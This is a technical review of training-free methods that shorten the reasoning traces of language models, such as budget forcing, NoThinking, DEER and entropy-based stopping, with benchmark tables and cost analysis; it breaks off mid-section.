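# Shortening the reasoning of large language models without training: methods that act during generation, and their limits

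## Long reasoning traces and the ways to shorten them without training

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known early examples. This reasoning makes the models much better at mathematics, science and programming. It also makes them expensive to run, because every word takes computation to generate, and often the model could have given the same answer thousands of words earlier. Developers can retrain a model to be brief, or they can leave it unchanged and intervene while it writes, by capping the length of the thinking, stopping it when some signal suggests that the answer is ready, blocking words that tend to start another round of checking, or pushing the model's internal activations towards brevity.

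### From logits to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. Lowering $T$ makes the top-scoring tokens more likely. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Experiments with reasoning models commonly set $T$ to 0.6, so the same question yields a different text on each run. Between tokens, the software can also control the text by changing a logit or appending a token that the model did not pick.

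A reasoning model's output has two stages, a reasoning trace and then a conclusion. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model opens the trace with one special token and closes it with another, the end-of-thinking token, before writing its conclusion. In the trace, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a result and perhaps tries something else. It often starts a new chunk with a reflection word such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively".

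*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) puts the two stages into one formula, with $x$ for the prompt, $t$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer:

$$\pi(t, y \mid x) = \pi(t \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, t)$$

The second factor makes shortening possible. The model will write an answer after any trace, even one cut off in the middle, but the quality of that answer depends on where the cut falls.

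### Why traces run long

Yang and colleagues argue that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning has taught these models to adjust the length of their reasoning as they go, though this is a diagnosis rather than an experimental result. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, ran six openly available models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The average trace was 8,281 tokens long. Removing the thinking entirely reduced average accuracy from 72% to 36%.

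Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. To identify it, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut a trace after every step and make the model answer from the reasoning so far. They count everything after the first cut that yields the correct answer as overthinking. They call it verbose if the full trace still ends in the correct answer, and harmful if the full trace ends in a wrong one.

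To measure the waste, Guan and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from each model, cut each trace at intervals of roughly 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at every cut. For each trace, they identified the cut with the highest share of correct answers, choosing the earliest if several tied. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after this best cut, and answers from the full trace were 9.03 percentage points less accurate than answers from the best cut.

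Both figures are probably too high, because they come from picking the best cut after the fact, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true maximum. Consistent with this, the figures in the same paper rise to 74.7% and 11.1 points with 4 answers per cut instead of 16. Other definitions of the waste give somewhat different shares. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens generated after the model has reached its final answer, and finds that they make up 41–52% of reasoning tokens in five models. In *Settle* (2026), a study of learned stopping, about 88% of Qwen3-4B's traces on competition mathematics reached a correct answer early, typically a fifth of the way through, and kept it.

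The evidence that long traces waste tokens is stronger than the evidence that they make models lose correct answers. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 379 points at which a small DeepSeek model already held a correct answer to a mathematics problem, chosen regardless of how the original trace ended. They let the model continue four times from each point. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average, and at 348 of the 379 points all four continuations kept the right answer. Even a stopping rule that used the answer key to choose the best checkpoint in every trace gained only about two points over full reasoning, while saving 39% of the tokens. In mathematics, then, the main benefit of stopping early is saving tokens. Science questions may be different, since the drop that Guan and colleagues measured was 1.8 points on competition mathematics and 17.0 on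 graduate-level science.

### What counts as training-free

A training-free method leaves the model's weights unchanged and fits no separate predictor, though it may need a set of example questions to calibrate a threshold or to compute a steering vector. Several other techniques attack the same waste by different means:

- Fine-tuning for brevity, for instance by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length, changes the weights and, as Min and colleagues note, typically needs a new training run for each model.
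- Prompts that ask for brevity change the input and leave the generation alone; in Min and colleagues' tests one such prompt, with a word limit, took the average accuracy of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 81.7% to 54.3%.
- Skipping network layers also goes by the name of early exit, but it saves computation within each token instead of reducing the number of tokens, and Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, find that newer models offer less room for it.

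Some methods leave the language model unchanged but train a small classifier to decide when it should stop. These methods are not training-free, but they are useful comparisons because they act during generation.

### Cutting a trace and changing one

Early-exit methods look more varied than they are. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, describe all of them with the same four parts. A checkpoint function determines, after each new token, whether this is a place to consider stopping. At a checkpoint the method reads a signal, such as the probabilities of the next tokens, the model's internal activations, or a trial answer drawn from the unfinished trace. A stopping rule turns the signal into a decision. If the decision is to stop, an intervention closes the trace, usually by inserting the end-of-thinking token, and the model writes its answer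 from what it has:

$$y \sim M(\cdot \mid x,\; r_t \circ \tau)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $r_t$ is the first $t$ tokens of the trace, $\tau$ is the intervention, and $\circ$ joins $r_t$ and $\tau$.

DEER, by Yang and colleagues, is a typical case. Its checkpoints are the places where the model writes a reflection word. At each checkpoint the model produces a trial answer, and the signal is its confidence in that answer. The rule is to intervene if the confidence reaches a fixed threshold, and the intervention is to insert the end-of-thinking token. Otherwise, the software discards the trial answer and resumes the trace where it left off. A plain token limit also fits the scheme, with one checkpoint, no signal and a rule that always stops the reasoning.

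An exit of this sort does not change the tokens before the cut, so researchers can store one full trace and test any number of stopping rules on it. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods this way, and Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of the rule that stops when repeated trial answers agree. Because all the rules are tested on the same traces, a difference between two of them cannot come from one having received more favorable traces by chance.

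A second family of methods changes the trace instead of choosing where to cut it. NoWait suppresses reflection words, so the model has fewer chances to re-check its work and tends to reach its end-of-thinking token sooner. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations at each step, which makes its writing terser. Neither method requires judging whether an answer is ready or using tokens on trial answers.

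Methods that block words are harder to evaluate. Blocking a single word can change everything after it, so each setting needs new traces rather than stored ones. Nguyen and colleagues leave this family out of their comparison for that reason. Traces also vary widely by chance. When Guan and colleagues compared pairs of traces from the same model on the same question, the share of tokens after the best cut differed by 20 percentage points on average. The families also overlap. NEAT, for example, monitors neurons associated with the end of reasoning, exits when they respond strongly, and only suppresses reflection words when they respond weakly.

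### Gross and net saving

A rule that relies on trial answers spends tokens in order to save them. Mo and colleagues separate the two effects. Let $B$ be the length of the full trace, $s$ the position at which the rule stops, and $p$ the number of tokens it has spent on trial answers by then:

$$\text{gross saving} = \frac{B - s}{B}, \qquad \text{net saving} = \frac{B - s - p}{B}$$

Suppose a full trace has 10,000 tokens, but a rule stops it at 6,000, and the model generates a 32-token trial answer after every 64 tokens of the trace. That makes 93 trial answers (6,000 / 64, rounded down), which total 2,976 tokens. The gross saving is 40%, but counting the trial answers reduces the net saving to (10,000 − 6,000 − 2,976) / 10,000, or about 10%.

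On this schedule, every 64 tokens of trace add 32 tokens of trial answer, so the run produces 50% more tokens than the trace alone. A rule that stops more than two-thirds of the way through therefore produces more tokens than no rule. Drawing a trial answer every 512 tokens would reduce the number of trial answers to 11 and raise the net saving to 36%, provided the rule still stopped at 6,000 tokens. It might not, because it would have far fewer chances to stop.

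Such losses do occur. When Min and colleagues ran DEER on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B and counted every generated token, DEER used more than four times as many tokens as full reasoning on one set of science questions (a "saving" of −313%). On the same model, Dynasor, which stops when trial answers agree, used 9% more tokens than full reasoning on competition mathematics.

Published savings may leave out the tokens used for trial answers. Mo and colleagues point out that the original reports on both DEER and Dynasor do this. The effect can be minor: in one of their replays of DEER, it was about two percentage points (30.3% against 28.2%). But it depends on the model and on how often the method generates a trial answer, so readers cannot correct for it without the raw token counts.

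Nguyen and colleagues also count the tokens in the final answer, which matters if a model writes a longer answer when its reasoning is cut off early. None of these token counts includes the work of processing the trace again before each trial answer. That work is small only when the server reuses stored computation.

### The test sets and the models

Most studies of early exit use the same few sets of questions. The first four in the table below are mathematics, ordered roughly from easy to hard. The other four cover science, general academic knowledge, programming and common misconceptions, and are not part of this ordering. The last column gives averages over the six models used by Guan and colleagues, for the sets they tested.

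| Test set | Questions | Content | Form of answer | Accuracy; trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Grade-school word problems | Short free text | |
| MATH-500 | 500 | High-school competition problems | Short free text | 94.6%; 3,678 tokens |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | American Mathematics Competitions | Short free text | |
| AIME | 30 per year | American Invitational Mathematics Examination | Short free text | 67.2%; 13,121 tokens |
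| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology | Multiple choice | 63.2%; 5,668 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro | 2,406 in the subset Nguyen and colleagues use | Many academic subjects | Multiple choice | |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 to 1,055, by version | Competitive programming | Code, run against tests | 62.1%; 10,659 tokens |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Questions that invite common false beliefs | Multiple choice | |

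Methods that generate trial answers need only a few tokens for a mathematics problem or a multiple-choice question, but a whole program for a programming task. On a benchmark as small as AIME, with 30 questions a year, each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so an apparent gain or loss of three points may come from one changed answer.

The models are mostly open-weight ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which a university group can run and modify during generation. Many of them are distilled models. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which Yang and colleagues and most later studies use, consists of smaller models fine-tuned on reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. DeepSeek-R1 itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which reinforced those of its own traces that led to correct answers. A distilled model may therefore copy the phrasing of a re-check, the "Wait" and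 what usually follows it, although its own training never rewarded re-checks for catching errors. A method that works well on distilled models may not carry over to models trained directly by reinforcement learning.

Model families differ even before any shortening method is applied. Guan and colleagues found that the share of tokens after the best cut was 65–69% for three distilled DeepSeek models, 70–74% for two Qwen3 models and 41% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Going from full traces to no thinking at all lowered the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 83% to 29%, and that of the largest distilled model from 71% to 44%.

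## Stopping at a fixed token limit

The simplest stopping rule is a token limit that the user chooses in advance. It needs no trial answers, so its gross and net savings are equal. It also caps the length of every trace, but choosing the right limit is difficult.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced the technique in January 2025 and named it budget forcing. OpenAI had shown with o1 that longer thinking raises accuracy, but had not published its method, and they wanted the simplest way to reproduce the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model, and then controlled the thinking of the resulting model, s1-32B, from outside:

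1. The model writes its trace as usual while the software counts tokens.
2. At the maximum, the software appends the end-of-thinking token and, optionally, the words "Final Answer:".
3. If the model tries to close the trace too early, the software blocks the end-of-thinking token and can append "Wait". The model then continues reasoning.

In one example, s1-32B counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the software adds "Wait", the model rereads the question and counts three.

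Lengthening the trace in this way raised s1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gain had levelled off by the sixth time the software blocked the ending, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The appended word mattered somewhat. Blocking the ending twice without adding a word lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 57.6% to 55.1%, whereas adding "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" raised it to 59.6%. DEER and NoWait later used the same words to shorten reasoning.

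A fixed token limit shortens reasoning more reliably than a request in the prompt because the model cannot exceed it. When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a maximum number of thinking tokens in the prompt, s1-32B stayed within it in only two of five test runs. Stating a maximum number of steps worked little better, because the model wrote shorter steps when it was allowed more of them. A very high token limit can even improve accuracy slightly, since it makes a model stuck in a loop stop and give its best guess.

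### A limit of zero

At the extreme, the software closes the trace before the model has written any of it. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) call this NoThinking in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They fill the trace with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," add the end-of-thinking token, and let the model continue. *AdaptThink* (2025) simplifies the method by leaving the trace empty. In both versions the model can still show its working in the answer, so removing the exploratory trace does not necessarily remove all reasoning.

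Ma and colleagues tested NoThinking mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where it used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than normal thinking. With one attempt per problem, it matched normal thinking on two sets of formal proofs but scored lower on the mathematics and programming sets. They then gave both modes the same total token budget and forced a final answer when the budget ran out. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking 28.9%, probably because the model is still exploring 700 tokens into a normal trace, while under NoThinking it may already have written most of a solution. With around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking again scored higher on single attempts. NoThinking also did well when the model could try each problem several times, which is most useful where a proof checker can pick out a correct attempt.

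*ThinkLess* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) places the end-of-thinking token directly after the start token and adds a short instruction about the form of the answer. On three distilled models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it cut the average number of tokens by 71–83% and changed average accuracy over four test sets by −1.8 to +0.6 points.

In those averages, losses on some tests offset gains on others. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about 5 points on both MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of difficult logic and language tasks, but gained 3 on GPQA. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 30.8% to 40.9% on GPQA, but this gain may be due more to a weak baseline than to ThinkLess. The experiment allowed about 8,000 tokens, and full traces on GPQA averaged 5,523, so many of them probably reached the limit before giving an answer. With a limit of 16,384 tokens in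 *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025), the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.5% on GPQA with its full trace and 19.2% with NoThinking.

A score of 19.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that some of the loss came from the format of the answers. Li and colleagues found this problem in their own tests, where a model without a trace sometimes gave the value "18" when the question asked for an option's letter, and the marking script counted the answer as wrong. Adding the format instruction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA score from 31.3% to 40.9%.

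### Models that reason anyway

Closing the trace does not always stop the reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking*, gave three models the NoThinking sentence and counted the questions on which the model nevertheless went on to check its work, backtrack or try alternatives:

| Model | GSM8K (1,319 questions) | MATH-500 (500) | AIME 2024 (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
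| QwQ-32B | 349 (26%) | 382 (76%) | 28 (93%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 74 (6%) | 254 (51%) | 26 (87%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 30 (2%) | 84 (17%) | 18 (60%) |

Qwen3-32B has a non-thinking mode, in which a direct answer follows an empty trace. The other two models learned to answer only after long reasoning, so an answer that follows a one-line trace is unlike anything they trained on. Tan and colleagues suggest that such models have internalized the reasoning process, and that a fake trace may cause them to start reasoning again. The table is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because the three models also differ in other ways.

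Whether a model keeps reasoning after the inserted sentence depends on the question's difficulty as well as the model's training. Zhu and colleagues measured the sentence's perplexity, which is higher the less the model expects the words. It was 19–42% higher on questions where the model went on to reason, so "I have finished thinking" was a less likely continuation after a hard question. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) also reports that models recover reasoning steps after their trace is suppressed, and bases a training method on this.

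Reasoning of this kind can be shorter without being less accurate. On the 30 GSM8K questions where Qwen3-32B reasoned anyway, it got 28 right, as many as with a normal trace, and the average length fell from 4,104 tokens to 735. When a model does skip the reasoning, accuracy tends to fall on hard problems, although there is little evidence for the hardest ones. For instance, the distilled model's drop from 75% to 25% on AIME 2024 was measured on only the four problems that it answered directly.

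Limiting the trace to zero tokens therefore does not guarantee a saving. In tests by Tan and colleagues, NoThinking made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write 12% fewer tokens on GSM8K, but 2.5% more on MATH-500 and 24.9% more on AIME 2025. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 also fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. Ma and colleagues found large savings with the same model, and it is unclear why the results differ. A firm limit has to count the tokens of the answer too.

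### Accuracy as the limit rises

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers*, measured how accuracy changes between no trace and a full one. They let each model write a complete trace without telling it about any limit, then cut the trace at several points. If the trace had ended before the cut, they kept the model's own answer. Otherwise they closed the trace and took the answer letter with the highest logit. Their zero-token condition is stricter than NoThinking because the model can't write any working before it answers. The table gives accuracy at each limit, with the share of traces still running in brackets. The MMLU-Pro columns use a sample of 500 questions.

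| Limit (tokens) | Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-14B, GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% (100%) | 37.4% (100%) | 43.4% (100%) |
| 512 | 60.0% (80.6%) | 42.4% (99.0%) | 64.1% (40.0%) |
| 2,048 | 70.8% (31.0%) | 53.5% (76.8%) | 71.1% (10.0%) |
| 8,192 | 76.6% (5.8%) | 59.1% (18.7%) | 72.9% (0.4%) |
| 16,384 | 76.4% (1.0%) | 62.6% (0%) | 72.9% (0%) |
| Full trace | 76.8% | 62.6% | 72.9% |

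Thinking raises Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU-Pro by 26 points. About 20 of those points come from the first 2,048 tokens, and nearly all the rest come from the next 6,000.

Carlon and colleagues tested whether a longer trace helps simply by giving the model more text to process before it answers. They replaced each cut trace with other text of the same length. Averaged over the token limits, Qwen3-14B scored 52% with its own traces, 43% with the same tokens in shuffled order, 39% with random tokens and 34% with the opening of a trace about a different question. The results for gpt-oss-20b fell in the same order. The benefit therefore depends on reasoning about the question at hand, and fluent reasoning about a different question is worse than random tokens.

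The traces still running at a high limit are a poor guide to the value of further thinking. Let $F(B)$ be the share of traces that have finished by limit $B$, $a_{\text{fin}}$ the accuracy on those questions, and $a_{\text{run}}$ the accuracy on the others. Overall accuracy is then

$$A(B) = F(B)\,a_{\text{fin}}(B) + \bigl(1 - F(B)\bigr)\,a_{\text{run}}(B)$$

For Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, $a_{\text{run}}$ is 52.4% at 512 tokens, 50.3% at 2,048 and 51.7% at 8,192. These figures cover fewer questions as the limit rises, from 403 at 512 tokens to only 29 at 8,192, and the questions that dropped out were mostly the easier ones. The nearly constant accuracy therefore does not show that the extra thinking achieves nothing. Solving the equation for $a_{\text{fin}}$ gives about 92% at 512 tokens and 80% at 2,048.

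Muennighoff and colleagues found a similar effect when they resampled answers from s1-32B until the trace fit within a limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They explain this by saying that short traces tend to be those in which the model was on the right track from the start, whereas long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Short traces can therefore be more accurate than long ones, even though cutting a long trace short usually lowers accuracy.

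### Cutting a long trace or requesting a short one

OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to work at low, medium or high reasoning effort, so users can also reduce token use by selecting a lower level in the prompt. Carlon and colleagues compared this with cutting high-effort traces short. For each question, they cut the high-effort trace at the length where the low- or medium-effort trace had ended by itself, then read an answer from both.

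The completed trace scored 14.5 to 26.3 points higher in all eight combinations of model, test set and effort setting. On MMLU-Pro, for example, gpt-oss-120b scored 75.5% with completed low-effort traces and 49.2% with high-effort traces of the same length.

Low effort wins at a tight token limit mainly because the model has already reached a conclusion, which does not mean that its reasoning is better token for token. When Carlon and colleagues cut every trace at 512 tokens, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.0 points higher on GPQA Diamond with low effort than with high effort. Cases in which only the low-effort trace had finished contributed 15.8 of those points, and cases in which neither had finished contributed 3.2. Across all eight comparisons, pairs in which neither trace had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and the difference between the two settings on these pairs was never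 clearly distinguishable from zero. High effort can still be more accurate if it has enough tokens to finish.

A model that finishes early and gets the answer wrong is also often nearly certain of its mistake, which accuracy does not measure. In 21–36% of the completed low- and medium-effort traces, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000, compared with 0.2–12% of the cut high-effort traces. Stopping rules that rely on confidence may therefore be unreliable.

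Qwen3-14B has no effort levels, so Carlon and colleagues tried stating the token limit in the prompt. This made the typical trace 12–17% shorter, but the size of the stated limit hardly mattered. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace was about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a stated limit of 16,384. When traces were cut off at the same point, stating the limit changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.0 points. At the tightest limit, 512 tokens, it worked better to tell the model, without giving a number, to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly. This raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens, the advantage of this instruction was one point, which could be chance.

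### Why one limit does not suit every problem

In April 2025, Yang and colleagues motivated DEER with a pilot study of how much of its reasoning trace a model needs. They let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B finish its reasoning, split each trace into steps at the reflection words, and excluded traces with five steps or fewer. They then kept only the first part of each remaining trace, from 20% to 90% of its steps, added the end-of-thinking token, and had the model answer.

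On AIME 2024, the model could answer about 75% of the sampled problems correctly at some early point, and 36.7% within the first half of the reasoning trace. It answered a few problems correctly only if it stopped early. These figures are upper limits, because finding the right stopping point requires the answer key.

How much reasoning was enough also varied with the subject. When reasoning stopped after 20% of the steps, 60.8% of the originally correct answers on MATH-500 were still correct, compared with 35.1% on GPQA. The real gap is probably wider, because a guess has a 25% chance of being right on GPQA and almost none on MATH-500. Stopping early also corrected some answers that had originally been wrong, and this worked best at 40% of the steps on MATH-500 and 50% on GPQA.

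A token limit is cruder than these percentages because the length of the full trace can't be known in advance. A limit of 2,048 tokens might remove four-fifths of one trace and nothing from another. Judging by the scores that Carlon and colleagues report, that limit lowers Qwen3-14B's score by 6.0 points on MMLU-Pro and 9.1 on GPQA Diamond, but lowers the scores of gpt-oss-120b, whose traces are shorter, by only 0.4 and 2.0. A limit tuned on one model or subject may be badly wrong for another.

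Even within one test set, a fixed limit tends to shorten the wrong traces. On MMLU-Pro, 94% of Qwen3-14B's traces have ended by 8,192 tokens, so a limit set there removes none of the overthinking in them. The traces it does shorten are mostly for harder questions. A lower limit removes more of the unneeded reasoning on easy questions, but it also interrupts more reasoning that was still needed. Unless the model was trained under a fixed budget, it has not learned to have an answer ready by the limit.

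### Choosing a mode before the first token

A method can also decide for each question whether the model should think at all. Tan and colleagues studied this choice in October 2025 and called it zero-step thinking, because the decision comes before the model writes any reasoning. They applied tests from early-exit methods once each, with the NoThinking sentence in place of the reasoning trace. If the test indicated that the model was ready to answer, the model answered immediately, and otherwise it thought at full length.

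Tests that decide whether to stop by prompting a model for a judgment did poorly. One method prompts a separate model to judge whether the reasoning so far is enough. When that model had only a stock sentence to judge, its output was always to keep thinking. Another method prompts the reasoning model to rate its own confidence. On GPQA Diamond, this led the distilled 7-billion-parameter model to skip thinking on 54.5% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to 29.3%.

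Signals from inside the model were safer. A test based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens in a trial answer saved 20.8% of the tokens on the same questions with no loss of accuracy. DEER's confidence test saved 2.1% and lost half a point of accuracy. But Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds for these tests by hand after seeing the results for each model and test set, so a user who had to fix a threshold beforehand should expect worse results. When they varied the thresholds on the 7-billion-parameter model, even the best method, a small trained classifier, sometimes did worse than choosing between the two modes at random. On the 32-billion-parameter model, choosing between the modes could gain little because NoThinking barely shortened the output.

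Testing before the first token is difficult because the test has only the question and an inserted sentence that is the same for every question. Once the model has written part of a real trace, the same test can also use the model's reasoning about the problem.

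## Stopping when the model is confident in a trial answer

DEER tests the model's confidence at each reflection word. It ends the trace if the trial answer scores above a threshold and otherwise lets the model continue. Yang and colleagues based it on the observation that models tend to give low probabilities to trial answers drawn from incomplete or faulty reasoning and high probabilities to those drawn from sound reasoning. In the main experiments of the first version, from April 2025, only the word "Wait" triggers a test. The software replaces it with a short prompt for the final answer, then computes the score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

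In one example of DEER, the model is given three corners of a parallelogram, (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4), and must find x + y for the fourth corner, where x is greater than 7. The model first finds x = 6 and y = −1, which breaks the condition, and its trial answer scores 0.73. Its next trial answer, 10, is also wrong and scores 0.53. The model then pairs the corners differently and finds (8, 9). Its trial answer, 17, is correct, and DEER ends the trace there because the answer scores 0.9993.

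### Averaging the token probabilities

For each token of the trial answer, DEER takes the highest probability that the model gives to any token in that position. The April version then computes the ordinary (arithmetic) mean over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p_i(v)$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ in position $i$. The version that Yang and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, uses the geometric mean instead, typically with a threshold of 0.95:

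$$C = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p_i(v)\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

The geometric mean is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a single improbable token. Suppose a trial answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.999, 0.999 and 0.855. The arithmetic mean is 0.951, so with a threshold of 0.95 the model stops. The geometric mean is 0.948, so it continues. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the three token probabilities, 0.853, which is lower than either mean.

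The geometric mean was in the code before it was in the ICLR paper, as a fix for Qwen3 models. According to the notes in the code repository, GitHub's *DEER* (2025), these models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. For them, the code uses the geometric mean and also requires the model to write the end-of-thinking token itself after the trial answer.

Yang and colleagues found little difference between thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97 with the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 reduced accuracy sharply and shortened the reasoning only slightly more. The ICLR version gives a wider stable range, from 0.9 to 0.97, perhaps because it uses the geometric mean, which is never higher than the arithmetic mean, so the same threshold is stricter.

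The choice of reflection word affects both trace length and accuracy. On the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, checking at "Wait" split the average trace into 34 pieces and shortened it by 43%, with an average accuracy of 69.3%. Checking at "Alternatively" gave only 10 pieces, each about three and a half times as long, and shortened the trace by 31%, but accuracy rose to 72.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the longer pieces, which give the model a more complete line of reasoning when it has to answer. Fewer checks also mean fewer chances to stop by mistake. The ICLR version can also check at paragraph breaks where the model is unsure how to begin the next step, instead of at reflection words, and this worked about as well.

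### DEER's results in its authors' tests

The April 2025 experiments used four distilled DeepSeek models. Each cell below gives accuracy with full reasoning, accuracy with DEER, and the change in output length, measured in words in this version.

| Model size | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 68.4 → 73.2 (−49%) | 42.5 → 47.5 (−28%) | 5.6 → 6.6 (−33%) | 20.0 → 20.0 (−21%) |
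| 7B | 86.0 → 87.4 (−44%) | 70.0 → 82.5 (−35%) | 24.8 → 27.3 (−34%) | 26.7 → 33.3 (−15%) |
| 14B | 86.0 → 87.0 (−43%) | 82.5 → 77.5 (−49%) | 52.0 → 52.5 (−41%) | 50.0 → 60.0 (−42%) |
| 32B | 89.2 → 88.6 (−54%) | 87.5 → 87.5 (−25%) | 48.5 → 59.1 (−41%) | 56.7 → 63.3 (−34%) |

Average accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.7 points, depending on the model, but some of the baselines are very low. The smallest model scored 5.6% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%, so many of its full traces must have ended without a usable answer. Yang and colleagues show one such trace, on a MATH-500 problem, which repeats "Wait, so which approach is correct?" until it reaches the 16,384-token limit. Part of DEER's gain may therefore come from getting answers out of traces that would otherwise have reached the limit.

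Small net changes in accuracy also hide larger gains and losses on individual problems. Yang and colleagues counted the problems that each model solved with DEER, with full reasoning, or with both. By their totals, the 7B model gained 31 problems on MATH-500 by stopping early and lost 24, a net gain of 1.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, the 14B model gained 26 questions and lost 25, a net gain of half a point. Some of those changes are probably lucky or unlucky guesses among four options, but the net figure still understates the change for a user who cares about particular questions.

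The ICLR version covers 11 models and 10 test sets. Yang and colleagues report traces 19.1% to 80.1% shorter on average, with accuracy up by 0.3% to 5.0%. These figures date from the revision of 17 May 2025, less than four weeks after the first version. The top of the range comes from programming, where the traces kept only about a fifth of their length. On mathematics and science the savings are smaller, as the results for three of the models show:

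| Test set | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.6 → 90.6 (−38%) | 95.1 → 95.3 (−59%) | 96.7 → 96.3 (−32%) |
| MATH-500 | 87.4 → 89.8 (−45%) | 93.8 → 94.0 (−32%) | 93.8 → 94.6 (−26%) |
| AMC 2023 | 78.8 → 85.0 (−35%) | 95.0 → 95.0 (−33%) | 92.5 → 95.0 (−15%) |
| AIME 2024 | 41.7 → 49.2 (−29%) | 70.0 → 76.7 (−30%) | 66.7 → 70.0 (−7%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 23.7 → 31.3 (−47%) | 60.1 → 57.6 (−61%) | 63.1 → 64.1 (−16%) |

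Other groups have had less success with DEER on Qwen3 models. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the 8B, 14B and 32B versions, where it shortened the output by 23–30% but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points. On GPQA Diamond, it shortened Qwen3-14B's output by only 5%, compared with the 61% in the table above, and it is unclear why. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, where accuracy fell from 77.1% to 63.3% on AIME 2024 and from 76.2% to 60.0% on AIME 2025. Both groups were comparing DEER with their own methods, so they had less reason than its inventors to find its best settings. Even so, DEER's gains in accuracy look much less dependable than its reductions in length.

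### Signals that need no trial answer

A trial answer costs tokens, and two methods avoid it by looking at a single next-token distribution.

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, insert the end-of-thinking token after each paragraph of the trace and measure how uncertain the model is about the token that would come next. Their measure is entropy:

$$\text{EAT}_n = -\sum_{v} p_n(v)\,\log p_n(v)$$

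Here $p_n$ is the distribution over the next token after $n$ paragraphs and the inserted end-of-thinking token. The entropy is 0.69 if the model gives two tokens 50% each, and 0.06 if it gives one 99% and the other 1%. After measuring the entropy, the software removes the inserted token and the model continues the trace.

In their plots, this entropy falls and levels off at about the point where accuracy stops improving. The stopping rule therefore tests whether the entropy has settled, using a running mean $\hat M$ and a running variance $\hat V$:

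$$\hat M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\hat M + \alpha\,\text{EAT}_n, \qquad \hat V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\hat V + \alpha\,(\text{EAT}_n - \hat M)^2$$

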